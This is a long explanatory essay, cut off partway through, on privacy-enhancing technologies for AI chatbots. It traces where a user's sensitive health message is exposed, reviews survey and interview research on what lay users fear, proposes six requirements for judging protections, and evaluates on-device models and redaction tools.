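# Privacy-enhancing technologies for AI and whether they meet the needs of non-technical users

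## What privacy-enhancing technologies do in an AI product

Privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs, are technical methods that limit what others can learn from personal data while it is in use. Some scramble data so that a computer can work on it without reading it. Others add random noise to statistics, or keep data on its owner's device and send out only what a service needs. Hospitals, banks and government departments took an interest in PETs before chatbots became common, because they hold records that they want to study but cannot freely share. In AI products, PETs can also protect what people type. A lay user, meaning a person without training in computing or security, may tell a chatbot something she has told nobody else, and the text normally travels to computers controlled by the provider, the company that runs the service.

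Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) have no single agreed definition. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds (2023) collected twenty years of definitions in *Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a report for the OECD (a body of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments). In 2002 the OECD described PETs largely as tools that let individuals choose when and to whom they disclosed things. By 2022 Singapore's regulator was describing them as a way for "data providers" to make data available for analysis without handing over the original. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds attribute the change to problems with "notice and consent", the approach in which a company tells people what it will do and people agree to it. As confidence in that approach fell, responsibility for protection moved from the person to the organisation that holds the data. This was probably the right move, since few people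 read the notices. It also means that an organisation installs the typical PET of the 2020s, and the person whose data it protects may never see it.

### One message, followed from the phone

A woman might write to a chatbot on her phone that she found a lump in her breast two weeks ago, that her sister had cancer at 38, and that she is wondering whether to tell her manager before she books a scan. That one message contains health details about two people and information about her job.

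Anyone who can unlock the phone can read the message, and so can malicious software on it. The app may also collect more than she typed. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the mobile app for Google's chatbot can collect call and message logs, contacts, the list of installed apps and the content of the screen, depending on the permissions she has given it.

The app encrypts the message before sending it, so the owner of the café wifi and the phone company cannot read it, but they can see that her phone contacted the service, and when. The provider receives other data along with the text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, records her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), the type of browser and the time of each request, and uses the address to work out roughly where she is, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026).

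The encryption ends when the message reaches the server's memory. Ordinary encryption works well for data in transit and data at rest on a disk, but not for what security engineers call data in use. Oualha (2025) notes in *SoK*, a survey of PETs in AI, that inference, the running of a trained model on a user's input to produce an answer, takes that input unprotected. While the model processes her question, an administrator with enough access to the machine could read it, as could the cloud company that owns the machine or an intruder who has broken in. Automated filters also scan it, since OpenAI monitors what people submit to catch misuse. If the chatbot searches the web or calls a connected app, part of the question may go to another company with its own privacy policy.

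End-to-end encryption, which messaging apps use, keeps a message secret from everyone except the two ends of the conversation. In a chatbot conversation, the provider's server is one of those ends, so the encryption alone does not keep the message secret from the provider.

The service also saves the exchange so that she can scroll back to it. OpenAI keeps a chat until she deletes it, then clears it from its systems within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it or has already unlinked the chat from her account. Google keeps chats for 18 months by default, which she can change to three months, 36 months or no limit. Both companies offer a more private mode, but OpenAI may still keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. A partner who knows her password can read the stored history. If her employer supplied the account, the administrator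 may be able to read it too. Government authorities can obtain it through a legal demand, and a firm that buys the provider may acquire it.

People at the company may also read the message. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors can open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user who has asked for support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. She can opt out of the last. Google sends a subset of chats to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if she deletes her own copy. Google disconnects chats from accounts before the outside firms receive them, but the lump, the sister and the manager are still in the text, and a reviewer who knew her might recognise her from those details.

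The companies are fairly open about this. OpenAI asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", and Google gives a similar warning. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* recommends caution with health records and medical information. For a woman who has just found a lump, these warnings come close to advice not to ask a chatbot about it.

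If she has left the relevant setting on, the provider may also use her message to train its next model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to then keep the message for up to five years without her identity attached. Switching the setting off stops later use, but it does not remove the message from models already trained on it or from training runs under way.

The model's later answers are the last point of exposure, and the hardest to picture. A language model can memorise passages of its training text and repeat them word for word to a stranger. Oualha reports that models memorise text more readily when it occurs many times, which makes a single chat like hers less likely to be memorised. Oualha also reports that they tend to memorise rare or unusual cases, and many medical histories are unusual. The danger to any one message is probably small, but memorisation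 is hard to undo. The straightforward way to remove something from a model is to retrain the model without it, which may take months for a large one. In a background note for a workshop on PETs and AI, the OECD (2024) found it unclear how far PETs could help remove information from a model after training.

### Promises and guarantees

Most of her protections along this path are promises, meaning they depend on the provider keeping its word. A guarantee is a protection that hardware or mathematics enforces under stated assumptions.

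Most chatbots now have some form of setting that tells the provider not to train on a user's chats. When a user turns it on, their messages still go to the same server and stay there in the same readable form, but the provider's software should leave them out of training data. The user cannot verify that it does. A small model that runs entirely on the user's phone sends no copy to the provider, so the provider could not train on those messages even if it later changed its policy.

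Providers can change their privacy policies. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's help page *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* stated that the company would not train on conversations from its consumer plans by default. By that autumn, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, Anthropic had turned training on by default and users had to opt out. The change was public, and the five-year retention applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes with the setting on. But users who had chosen the product for its earlier policy now had to find the setting and turn it off.

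Promises are still useful because courts and regulators can hold a company to them, and because they cover matters that technology cannot settle, such as whether a company may sell data it lawfully holds. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds insist that PETs must work alongside legal duties and cannot replace them. Guarantees can also fail if their assumptions are wrong, for example if the chip has a flaw, two companies secretly cooperate, or the app on the phone is not the one the engineers described.

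A PET also does not always give the user a guarantee. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds count the removal of identifying details among the PETs. Google uses a method of this kind when it disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them. This gives users some protection from the reviewers but none from Google, which does the disconnecting, so users still have to rely on Google's promise.

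### Whom each technology stops

A threat model lists the parties a protection should stop and what engineers assume those parties can do. Oualha sorts attackers by position, inside or outside the system, and by conduct. An "honest-but-curious" party follows the system's rules but tries to learn whatever it can from the data that passes through, like a nosy administrator who reads the message about the lump. A malicious party breaks the rules, like an intruder who rewrites the server's software. A proof that a protection works against the administrator may not hold against the intruder.

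The table sets the main technologies against the path of the message.

| Technology | Point on the path | Party it stops | What it does nothing about |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing: the model runs on the phone | The network and every later point | The provider and everyone who gets data from it | Anyone who can unlock the phone; features that still contact a server |
| Redaction: software strips names and similar details before sending | The text, from the network onward | The provider and its reviewers, for the stripped details only | Whatever remains in the message; the account that sent it |
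| Trusted execution environment (TEE): hardware keeps code and data hidden from the machine's own operator | Server memory | The provider's administrators and the cloud company | Software inside the TEE that saves or forwards the message; the history on the phone |
| Homomorphic encryption: the server computes on data without decrypting it | Server memory | The provider | When the request came and from which connection |
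| Secure multiparty computation: several parties compute a result while none sees the others' inputs | Server memory, spread over several parties | Any one of the parties acting alone | Parties that pool what they hold |
| Federated learning: devices send model updates and keep the raw data | Training data | A provider that would otherwise collect the raw data | The question she sends to get an answer; what the updates themselves give away |
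| Differential privacy: a limit on how much one person's data can change a published result | The model's later outputs; published statistics | Outsiders who study the model or the statistics | The provider's own reading of the chat, where the provider adds the noise |

When a woman asks an AI product about a lump, federated learning and differential privacy apply after she has her answer. A company can truthfully advertise either one and still have a contractor read about the lump. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation protect her question while the product processes it, but they require a lot of computing.

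Engineers often combine the methods because each leaves some gap in protection. The OECD gives the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which has to learn to respond only to the phone's owner. Each iPhone trains a small model on its owner's voice and sends the resulting numbers, never the recordings, to a central server, which averages them with those from other phones. The numbers might still reveal something about the owner's voice, so the phone adds random noise during training to make the process differentially private.

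### Two tests of success

Designers of PETs aim for a provable limit on what a specified attacker can learn. This is a good standard because other specialists can check the proof and the limit does not depend on anyone's good intentions. Usability researchers, who have studied privacy since work on email encryption in the 1990s, ask whether a person can get the protection, use it correctly and know what it covers. Sun, Xu and Gao (2026) argue in *A Human-Centered Privacy Approach (HCP) to AI* that human factors determine how well any technical solution works, because users can understand a guarantee only when it fits their own picture of the system.

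A PET can pass the designer's test but fail the usability researcher's, even when the engineers have made no technical mistake. Suppose the provider trains its model with differential privacy and the proof is correct. The woman is worried that her manager will hear about the scan, perhaps through an account that her employer administers. The threat model didn't include the manager, so the proof doesn't address her worry. Or suppose the provider offers a server that its own staff cannot read, but only in a mode three menus down. The server doesn't protect people who stay in the ordinary mode. Even if she finds the private mode, she may feel safe enough to ask the assistant to email the clinic, which sends the details by a route that the protection doesn't cover.

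The reverse can also happen. A training switch with a plain label in an obvious place might do very well in a usability study. People would find it, set it as they wished and correctly describe what it does. But it would still be a promise that the company could change later.

Much of the official and professional writing on PETs does not address the second test because it is written for the organisations that install the technology. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) identifies two kinds of use, which are improving a model's performance through confidential and minimal use of input data, and letting partners build and share models confidentially. The OECD's earlier workshop note found that most documented uses occur while a company is building a model, before the public uses it. The note's tentative table of where each method helps lists TEEs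 as protecting the model, not the user's input, once the model is in use. *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is for data protection officers and others who work with large sets of personal data in finance, healthcare, research and government.

Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) wrote *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* for "non-technical" readers, by which they mean professionals who work on privacy without an engineering background. They report that even among these professionals, awareness of PETs lags and adoption remains low. Terzis (2025), in *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI*, argues more broadly that privacy built in from the start can give everyone a better and more trustworthy experience. That may well be right, but whether a product achieves this depends on who its users are afraid of, and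 engineers may not include those people in their threat model.

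## Find out what lay users need protected

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026, all of whom had used an AI assistant in the past month. More than 80% were concerned about how their conversations are used. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on what they type, and 18% had at some point paid for a plan with better privacy.

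Zou works at the company Profound and recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific's panel differs from AI users at large, so Zou weighted the answers by age and education to match an estimate of the AI-using population. The weighting changed the main figures by less than a percentage point on average. But only 72 respondents were 65 or older, and the sample includes people who use AI to write code, so lay users probably know somewhat less than these averages suggest.

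### Knowledge, concern and protective steps

Zou also looked at who protects their privacy, using a survey that counted how many of five steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, changing memory settings, using the assistant while signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. In a regression that held other factors fixed, people who knew whether their assistant trains on conversations had taken 0.34 more steps than people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps.

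Zou concludes from this that the problem is mainly people's lack of information, not their preferences. I accept only a weaker version of that claim, for three reasons.

- The two numbers use different units. A person either knows the policy or doesn't, but concern runs from 1 to 5. Someone at the top of the concern scale has taken about 0.67 more steps than someone at the bottom, which is twice the difference that knowledge makes. Concern looks weak partly because four in five people chose 4 or 5, so it does little to tell them apart.
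- The cause could run the other way. Someone who opens the settings to turn training off will learn the policy while doing so.
- The model explains little. Its R-squared is 0.18, meaning that it accounts for 18% of the variation between people in how many steps they take.

Knowledge probably helps, but even if the whole association were causal, teaching everyone the training policy would add about a third of a step for each person who learned it.

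### What people think happens to a chat

Awareness was also low in Britain two years earlier. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. Of these, 54% did not know that their inputs could help improve a model, and 77% were unsure whether they could opt out.

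Surveys can show that people don't know something, but interviews are better at showing what they believe instead. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, asked 19 ChatGPT users to explain how the system handles a message. Four described something close to magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight pictured a very good search engine that picks out keywords, looks them up and combines the results. The six who described a model that predicts one word after another all had technical backgrounds.

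Beliefs about training matter more for privacy. Eight of the 19 participants thought the company used their messages only to judge whether an answer was good. People who believe this have trouble seeing how a model could memorise their words. Only three participants raised the risk of memorisation before the interviewers explained it. Fourteen did not know they could opt out of training, and four of the five who did had technical backgrounds.

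Some mistaken beliefs make people worry more than they need to. Many chatbots have a memory feature, which keeps notes from a user's earlier chats to use in later ones. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study of this feature, some people believed that their saved memories were used to train the model and that other users might then be able to see them.

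Deletion confuses people too. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Participants suggested many ways to delete a conversation, including using the settings, contacting customer support, closing the browser and asking the chatbot to do it. One woman imagined typing "Delete" into the chat, but she had little confidence that this would work. That is only one person's guess, but it is a natural one because users make their other requests to a chatbot in plain words.

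Fifteen of the 18 thought the company would keep copies whatever they did. Google's handling of reviewed chats shows they are partly right. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a survey by Malki and colleagues with similar results. Many participants misunderstood what deletion and opting out do, and few used the privacy controls.

People who use chatbots for emotional support often feel that the conversation is private because nobody is judging them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots this way, through interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months. Participants told chatbots things they would not tell another person. The law protects those conversations much less than a therapist's notes. HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, does not cover them, and a court can order a company to produce them.

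In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), another interview study about mental health, many participants assumed that no outsider would care about their details. Kaleva and colleagues, summarising that research, add that some people believed HIPAA applied. So these users are disclosing a great deal, partly because some of them believe they have a legal protection that they don't.

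### Whom people fear

Twelve of the 19 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried about what institutions might do with their data, such as sell it, fail to delete it or let staff read it.

Zou estimated how much people would pay to ease these worries. Each respondent chose six times between two invented plans that differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how much each feature changed a plan's appeal and divided that by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. By this measure, respondents would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to avoid training. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

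The choices were hypothetical, so the dollar amounts are rough, but participants were willing to pay much more to avoid human review than to avoid training. Zou suggests that people imagine an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words. The experiment did not separate these readers, so it doesn't show which of them people would pay to keep out.

Interviews help identify what lay users need protected. Of the 18 people interviewed in the reproductive health study, twelve feared that companies would sell their data, nine feared government surveillance, three feared harassment by opponents of abortion, and two feared consequences at work. Nine participants lived in states with abortion bans, and six of them said they would avoid asking a chatbot about abortion because of the legal risk.

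In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, one participant feared that the chatbot might be "hooked up to the government" to track transgender people. Others found chatbots more private than people, especially if they had not yet come out, though a leak could out them.

People also worry about what those around them might find out. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that anyone who wanted to know her deepest insecurities could log in and read her questions. A student interviewed by Zhang and colleagues hoped that her professors would never learn that she used AI to write emails.

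*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that ran inside WhatsApp. Six of its users shared a phone, four with their mother and two with a sister. Participants with their own phones did not delete or archive the chats, because nobody else used those phones. For the women who shared one, a company reading the messages may have been a less immediate concern than a relative reading them.

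The next table compares these fears with the attackers that PET designers usually plan for.

| Whom people fear | How that party could get the chat | Place in typical PET designs |
|---|---|---|
| The company's staff and contractors | Reading chats on the server | Central: this is the "honest-but-curious" operator |
| Hackers | Breaking into the server, or stealing a password | Designs cover the break-in but usually not the stolen password |
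| Advertisers and data brokers | Buying data from the company | Covered indirectly: a company that cannot read a chat cannot sell its contents |
| The state | A legal demand to the company, or a search of the phone | Covered indirectly for the company's copy; not covered for the phone |
| An employer | Administering the work account | Usually absent |
| A partner, parent or sibling | Picking up the phone or logging in | Usually absent: the system takes this person for the user |
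| Other users of the chatbot | The model repeating what it memorised | Central to differential privacy |

Privacy-enhancing technologies meet users' needs quite well when strangers attack the provider's computers, but poorly when the threat is someone the user knows. Cryptography keeps out people who don't have the key, so it doesn't protect a user from a partner who knows their password.

Some evidence suggests that the recipient's identity matters less than I have implied. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone received their chats. The scenarios varied at random in who received the data, why, where, and on what terms. It made no significant difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a charity, a government agency or a large technology company. It did matter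 whether the user had known about the collection and whether anyone had removed names and other identifying details.

I think this result is compatible with the interviews. The average scenario scored 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness, so people disliked nearly all of the sharing, and even the significant factors changed that score by only one to four points. The recipients were all institutions, so nobody rated a scenario in which the chats went to their husband or their manager. The study still suggests that a company can't settle people's worries by choosing respectable recipients.

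### Do people care enough to act?

The main objection to building PETs for lay users is that people say they care about privacy but behave as if they don't. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and there is plenty of evidence for it. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Only three of Kaleva and colleagues' 18 participants had actively used their chatbot's privacy and security settings. If behaviour is the better guide to what people want, PETs solve a problem that few users have.

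In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave language models profiles of 1,000 real people from five earlier studies and had the models predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and a person's stated privacy attitudes were often not the most useful information for predicting their answers. I wouldn't put much weight on these results, because they measure how well language models guess, and much of the "behaviour" consists of survey answers.

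One reply to the objection is that people may want to act but not know enough to do so. Zou's regression and the interviews give this some support. After Zhang and colleagues told participants about the training opt-out, many wanted to use it, including some who were not worried about anything they had shared. In the reproductive health study, the only two people who used more elaborate protections had technical backgrounds.

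But Vecchione and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. Their study of 18 people can't overturn a survey of 1,999, especially as all 18 had already chosen to confide in a chatbot. Still, they plausibly attribute the finding to a "deficit of options", meaning that people can only protect themselves with the tools that companies provide.

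In August 2023, Zhang and colleagues observed that the easy-to-find way to opt out of training in ChatGPT also switched off the user's chat history. Users could opt out and keep their history through a form linked from a help article, but none of the 19 participants found it. Leaving training on therefore didn't show that a user was indifferent to it, since she may just have wanted to keep her old conversations.

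In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) found a similar lack of tools across apps in general. Their 12 interviewees managed their privacy manually, with improvised methods. When Xu and Li showed nine ideas for AI privacy assistants to 116 other people, the three most popular all dealt with data that people had already shared. Most PETs act before or when data is shared, so they may help little with what people most want to fix.

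The objection also leaves out much of what people do. Fifteen of Kaleva and colleagues' 18 participants held information back, and one wanted to ask about a miscarriage but decided not to. Fifteen of Zhang and colleagues' 19 edited what they typed, for example by giving a false name. Another participant wanted financial advice but was uncomfortable describing his income and children, so he asked in general terms, got a less helpful answer and gave up. Zou's five steps include nothing like this. These people are protecting their privacy, but they get worse answers as a result.

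The objection is partly right. Some people are comfortable: 15 of the 18 in the reproductive health study felt fine or neutral about asking a chatbot about most topics, though many made an exception for abortion. Others are resigned and believe that companies already have their data. Price also matters, since Zou's respondents named it as the main reason for 38% of their choices. I take this as a reason to make protection cheap and automatic rather than to leave it out, because it is hard to tell in advance who needs it, and someone's needs can change with a single question.

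### The six requirements

These findings suggest six requirements for judging a protection from a lay user's side. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. **The protection stops the party the user fears.** The shared phones in *Designing Around Stigma* and the fear of prosecution in the reproductive health interviews are the best evidence, because the two groups need different protections. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), researchers asked people about chatbots that respond with empathy. About half wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted to lock particular folders. A lock like that would do more for a woman who shares a phone with her mother than any encryption on the server.

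2. **It works without setup.** Fourteen of Zhang and colleagues' 19 participants didn't know that the training opt-out existed, and a setting can't protect people who have never heard of it. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with 26 people at a Dutch law faculty and 11 experts. Participants liked the idea of software that would spare them repeated privacy decisions, but they also wanted to be able to review and override what it did. So the protection should be on from the start, and the user should still be able to change it.

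3. **It costs little in quality, speed or money.** All 18 people in the reproductive health study used chatbots because they were easy and convenient, and one valued getting an answer "right away". Eight of Zhang and colleagues' participants accepted privacy risks to get the benefits, and two of them said that "you can't have it both ways". Zou's figures suggest that many people would pay something for privacy, but 82% never have.

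4. **It matches what the screen implies.** People act on what a product appears to promise. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), some participants took "local-only processing" to be about whether their chats would appear on their other devices. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants thought that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was safer than ChatGPT because it was "offline", when in fact it sent his code to a model in the cloud. A technically sound protection can do harm if its label leads people to share things that it doesn't cover.

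5. **Someone independent can check it.** One participant in the study of empathic chatbots wanted outside verification that companies delete chats as promised. In Xu and colleagues' focus groups, people said that they would trust a privacy assistant more if its code were open for others to inspect. This is fairly thin evidence, and people at a law faculty are not typical users. A stronger argument comes from what happened to users who relied on a promise. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants chose Claude for its stated privacy protections, and Anthropic turned training on by default for consumer accounts in 2025. Few lay users will ever inspect code themselves, so the requirement is that someone else can do it for them.

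6. **It survives a lost phone or password.** The evidence here is indirect. Four of Zhang and colleagues' participants did not want to opt out of training if it meant giving up their chat history, and people in the reproductive health study valued being able to return to old conversations. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had spent months building a companion character in ChatGPT. He was distressed when a change of model altered it, and he could not properly recreate it elsewhere. People who care this much about their history will not want to lose it along with a phone. Yet that is what happens if the only key is on the phone, because the provider has nothing with which to restore the chats.

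The last requirement can conflict with the first. Any method that lets a user back into her account after she forgets the password might also let in a partner who can read her email or answer her security questions. If the provider can restore her history by itself, a court may be able to order it to. A designer has to decide whether losing the history or exposing it would be worse for the product's users, and the answer will be different for a recipe assistant than for a chatbot that people ask about abortion.

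## Keep data on the device, or remove details before sending

When a model runs on a user's own phone or laptop, the provider never receives their messages, but the most capable models need far more memory than a phone has. Engineers can shrink a model until it fits on the device, which usually makes its answers worse. Or they can keep the large model on the server and remove personal details from each message before it leaves the device.

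### Fitting a model into a phone

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. To answer at a reasonable speed, a device has to hold the parameters it is using in its working memory, which a phone also needs for its operating system and apps.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes (GB), the entire memory of many laptops. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 4 GB, which a phone with 8 GB of memory could just about hold. The conversation takes up some memory too, and more as it gets longer.

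Engineers call this reduction quantisation, a form of rounding. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so each parameter ends up slightly wrong. The rounding does less damage if developers imitate it during training, so that the model adapts to it. Apple did this for the language model for phones described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), which has about 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or about 0.75 GB in total.

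The other way to save memory is to use fewer parameters, but a smaller model can store fewer facts and tends to reason less well. In 2026 Apple partly avoided this tradeoff by keeping the 20 billion parameters of its larger on-device model in the phone's storage, which is cheaper than memory. When a request arrives, a small part of the model selects which other parts to load, so only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. At 4 bits each, the whole model would take up 10 GB and the active part 0.5 to 2 GB.

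### What on-device models do well

On-device models are good at small, well-defined jobs. Apple's graders preferred dictation from the 20-billion-parameter model 44.7% of the time and from the previous system 17.6% of the time. They also rated the newer model's speaking voice 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87.

On-device progress on general questions is slower. Apple's graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. For Apple's main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. Each model was compared only with its own predecessor, so these figures don't measure the gap between phone and server, but that gap probably grew. Apple also sends its hardest work, such as complex reasoning and operating other software, to its largest server model.

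Users may not notice when their data leaves the device. Apple includes Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, among the features that rely on server models. A woman who asks Siri about a lump therefore can't assume that her question stays on the phone, although Apple's servers have their own protections.

### Who has a phone that can run one

Apple's iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but its AI features need at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so the standard iPhone 15 gets none of them, according to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026). The 20-billion-parameter model needs 12 GB of memory, so even the iPhone 17, with 8 GB, can't run it. An analyst whom MacRumors cites expects next year's standard iPhone 18 to have 9 GB, which would still be too little.

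The models also take up to 14 GB of storage on the most capable iPhones, up from 8 GB, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* when iOS 27 came out. A person whose phone is full of photos has to delete some. The features don't support Arabic, Hindi or Polish, and they are unavailable in mainland China. At launch, Siri AI was not available on iPhones in the European Union.

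These limits affect people with less money the most. Phones with more memory cost more, and when prices rise, people keep their old phones longer. The women in the menstrual health study who shared a phone with their mother or sister are probably less likely than most to own a recent Pro model. People without a suitable phone can still use an ordinary chatbot, but then the provider receives everything they type.

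### Built in, or installed by the user

People can also install a model themselves, usually on a laptop. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) searched for publicly available tools that protect what people send to chatbots. They found 11, close to half of which relied on local models.

| Step | Model built into iOS 27 | Model the user installs on a laptop |
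|---|---|---|
| Getting it | She updates the phone, and the model comes with the system | She checks how much memory the laptop has, installs a program that runs models (Ollama is a common one), then picks a model that fits and downloads it |
| Using it | It works inside apps she already has, such as Mail and Messages | She opens a separate program or adds an extension to her browser |
| Where her text goes | Some features use the phone and others use Apple's servers | It stays on the laptop unless she connects the program to an online service |
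| Keeping it current | System updates replace old models | She has to look for better models and download them |

Lay users can do what the right-hand column requires if someone writes the instructions. In *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024), eight people, four of them with no technical background, followed a manual to install a browser extension that ran an 8-billion-parameter model on their own Macs. All eight succeeded. They gave it median ratings of 5 out of 7 for ease of use and 6.5 for comfort with its speed. But the researchers had supplied the manual and chosen people whose Macs had at least 16 GB of memory. Most lay users would first have to learn that local models exist, a problem covered by the second requirement. They don't have to learn this if the model arrives with a system update.

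Local models have one advantage that lay users can test themselves. If an app still answers a new question with wifi and mobile data switched off, the model is running on the device. The app could still upload the conversation once the user reconnects, so she has to trust its maker, or someone who has inspected the code, that it won't.

Neither route protects her from a partner who can unlock the device. A self-installed model may also keep the only copy of the history on the laptop, so she loses the history if the laptop is stolen and she has no backup.

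### Replacing details before the message leaves

Redaction tools let people keep using a large server model. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' interviews, described earlier, already edited their messages by hand, and these tools automate that work. Rescriber, the extension that the eight people installed, runs alongside ChatGPT in Chrome.

Suppose the woman types: "My sister Ruth had breast cancer at 38, and two weeks ago I found a lump. Should I tell Colin Marsh, my manager at Hexley Primary School, before I book a scan?" A tool like Rescriber would process this message in four steps.

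1. **Find the details.** The local model compares the text with a list of categories, including names, organisations, ages, dates and health information. It highlights Ruth, Colin Marsh, the school, 38, "two weeks ago", the cancer and the lump.
2. **Replace or generalise them.** She chooses what to do with each. She swaps the two names for NAME1 and NAME2, turns the school into "a school", and leaves the rest because the question depends on it.
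3. **Send the new text.** ChatGPT receives: "My sister NAME1 had breast cancer at 38, and two weeks ago I found a lump. Should I tell NAME2, my manager at a school, before I book a scan?"
4. **Restore the names.** If ChatGPT drafts an email that begins "Dear NAME2", the extension changes it back to "Dear Colin Marsh" on her screen. The list that links placeholders to names stays on her computer.

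The answer should be about as good as before. Redaction protects Ruth and Colin quite well, but it protects the woman much less. She is logged in to her own account, so the provider still knows that the account's owner works at a school and has found a lump. Redaction helps her more later, for example if the provider unlinks the chat from her account before a contractor reads it, or if a model memorises it.

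### What the tools miss

A tool can only replace the personal details it finds. Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber on 240 texts with known personal details. With the small local model, it found 63% of the details. A version that used GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, found 88%, but it sends the unredacted text to OpenAI, so it was useful only for comparison. Presidio, an older Microsoft tool that relies more on patterns and word lists than on a language model, found 68%. The local model missed slightly more details than Presidio but raised far fewer false alarms, which makes it less annoying to use.

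Twelve ChatGPT users then tried both versions of Rescriber without knowing which was which. They removed or generalised 8.0 details per satisfactory attempt with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the local one, but their ratings of how well the two protected them did not differ significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a real difference, but the result also fits the fact that users can't see what a redaction tool has missed unless they spot it themselves. One participant did notice a missed detail and said the tool "loses all of its reputability with me right away".

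The same study had more encouraging results on answer quality. Participants got a satisfactory answer in 84% of attempts. When GPT-4o compared the answers from those attempts with answers to the original messages, it rated most pairs about equal. The exception was a data table full of placeholders, which got noticeably worse answers.

A redaction tool that removes too much can ruin the answer. In the example, her sister's age at diagnosis matters because cancer in a close relative at 38 is more worrying than cancer at 75. Deleting the age would make the answer vaguer, while a false age could make it wrong, and she might not notice.

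*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. The researchers changed one statement at a time, had a server model answer, and used a separate model to score the answers. When the prompt asked for a specific task, deleting health details raised the score by only 0.19 points, but replacing them with invented ones lowered it by about 14, as did deleting details about relationships. When the user wanted a sympathetic conversation, inventing a health detail scored slightly higher than deleting it, presumably because the model had something to respond to. The points have no natural unit, but the pattern is a good reason not to apply one rule to every message.

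Liu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Veilmind-4B, to decide whether to keep, remove or replace each statement. At 4 bits, a model of that size would take up about 2 GB. In the mode that favours good answers, a judging model rated 86.8% of the answers as good as or better than the originals. In the mode that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the server, down from 52.6% before the extra training. Users who choose a "privacy" mode would probably expect a much lower figure. The judging model had also produced Veilmind's training examples, so its scores may be generous.

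No lay users took part in that evaluation. *RedactionBench* (2026) recruited 85 people, all with university degrees, but only to mark sensitive passages in documents that the researchers supplied. The newer tools may well find more than Rescriber does, but there is still little evidence on how lay users get on with them.

### What people give away without naming it

Even a tool that found every name and address would leave clues that help a model guess facts about the user. Someone who mentions a weekly night shift, a tram line and a child's exam reveals a good deal about her job, city and age. *Beyond PII* surveyed 240 Americans to test how well people notice such clues. Each participant saw four short texts from a set of 32 artificial online comments. Each text allowed a model to guess one of eight facts about its writer, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely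 a model was to guess each fact, learned the right answer, and then rewrote the text to block the guess without changing its meaning.

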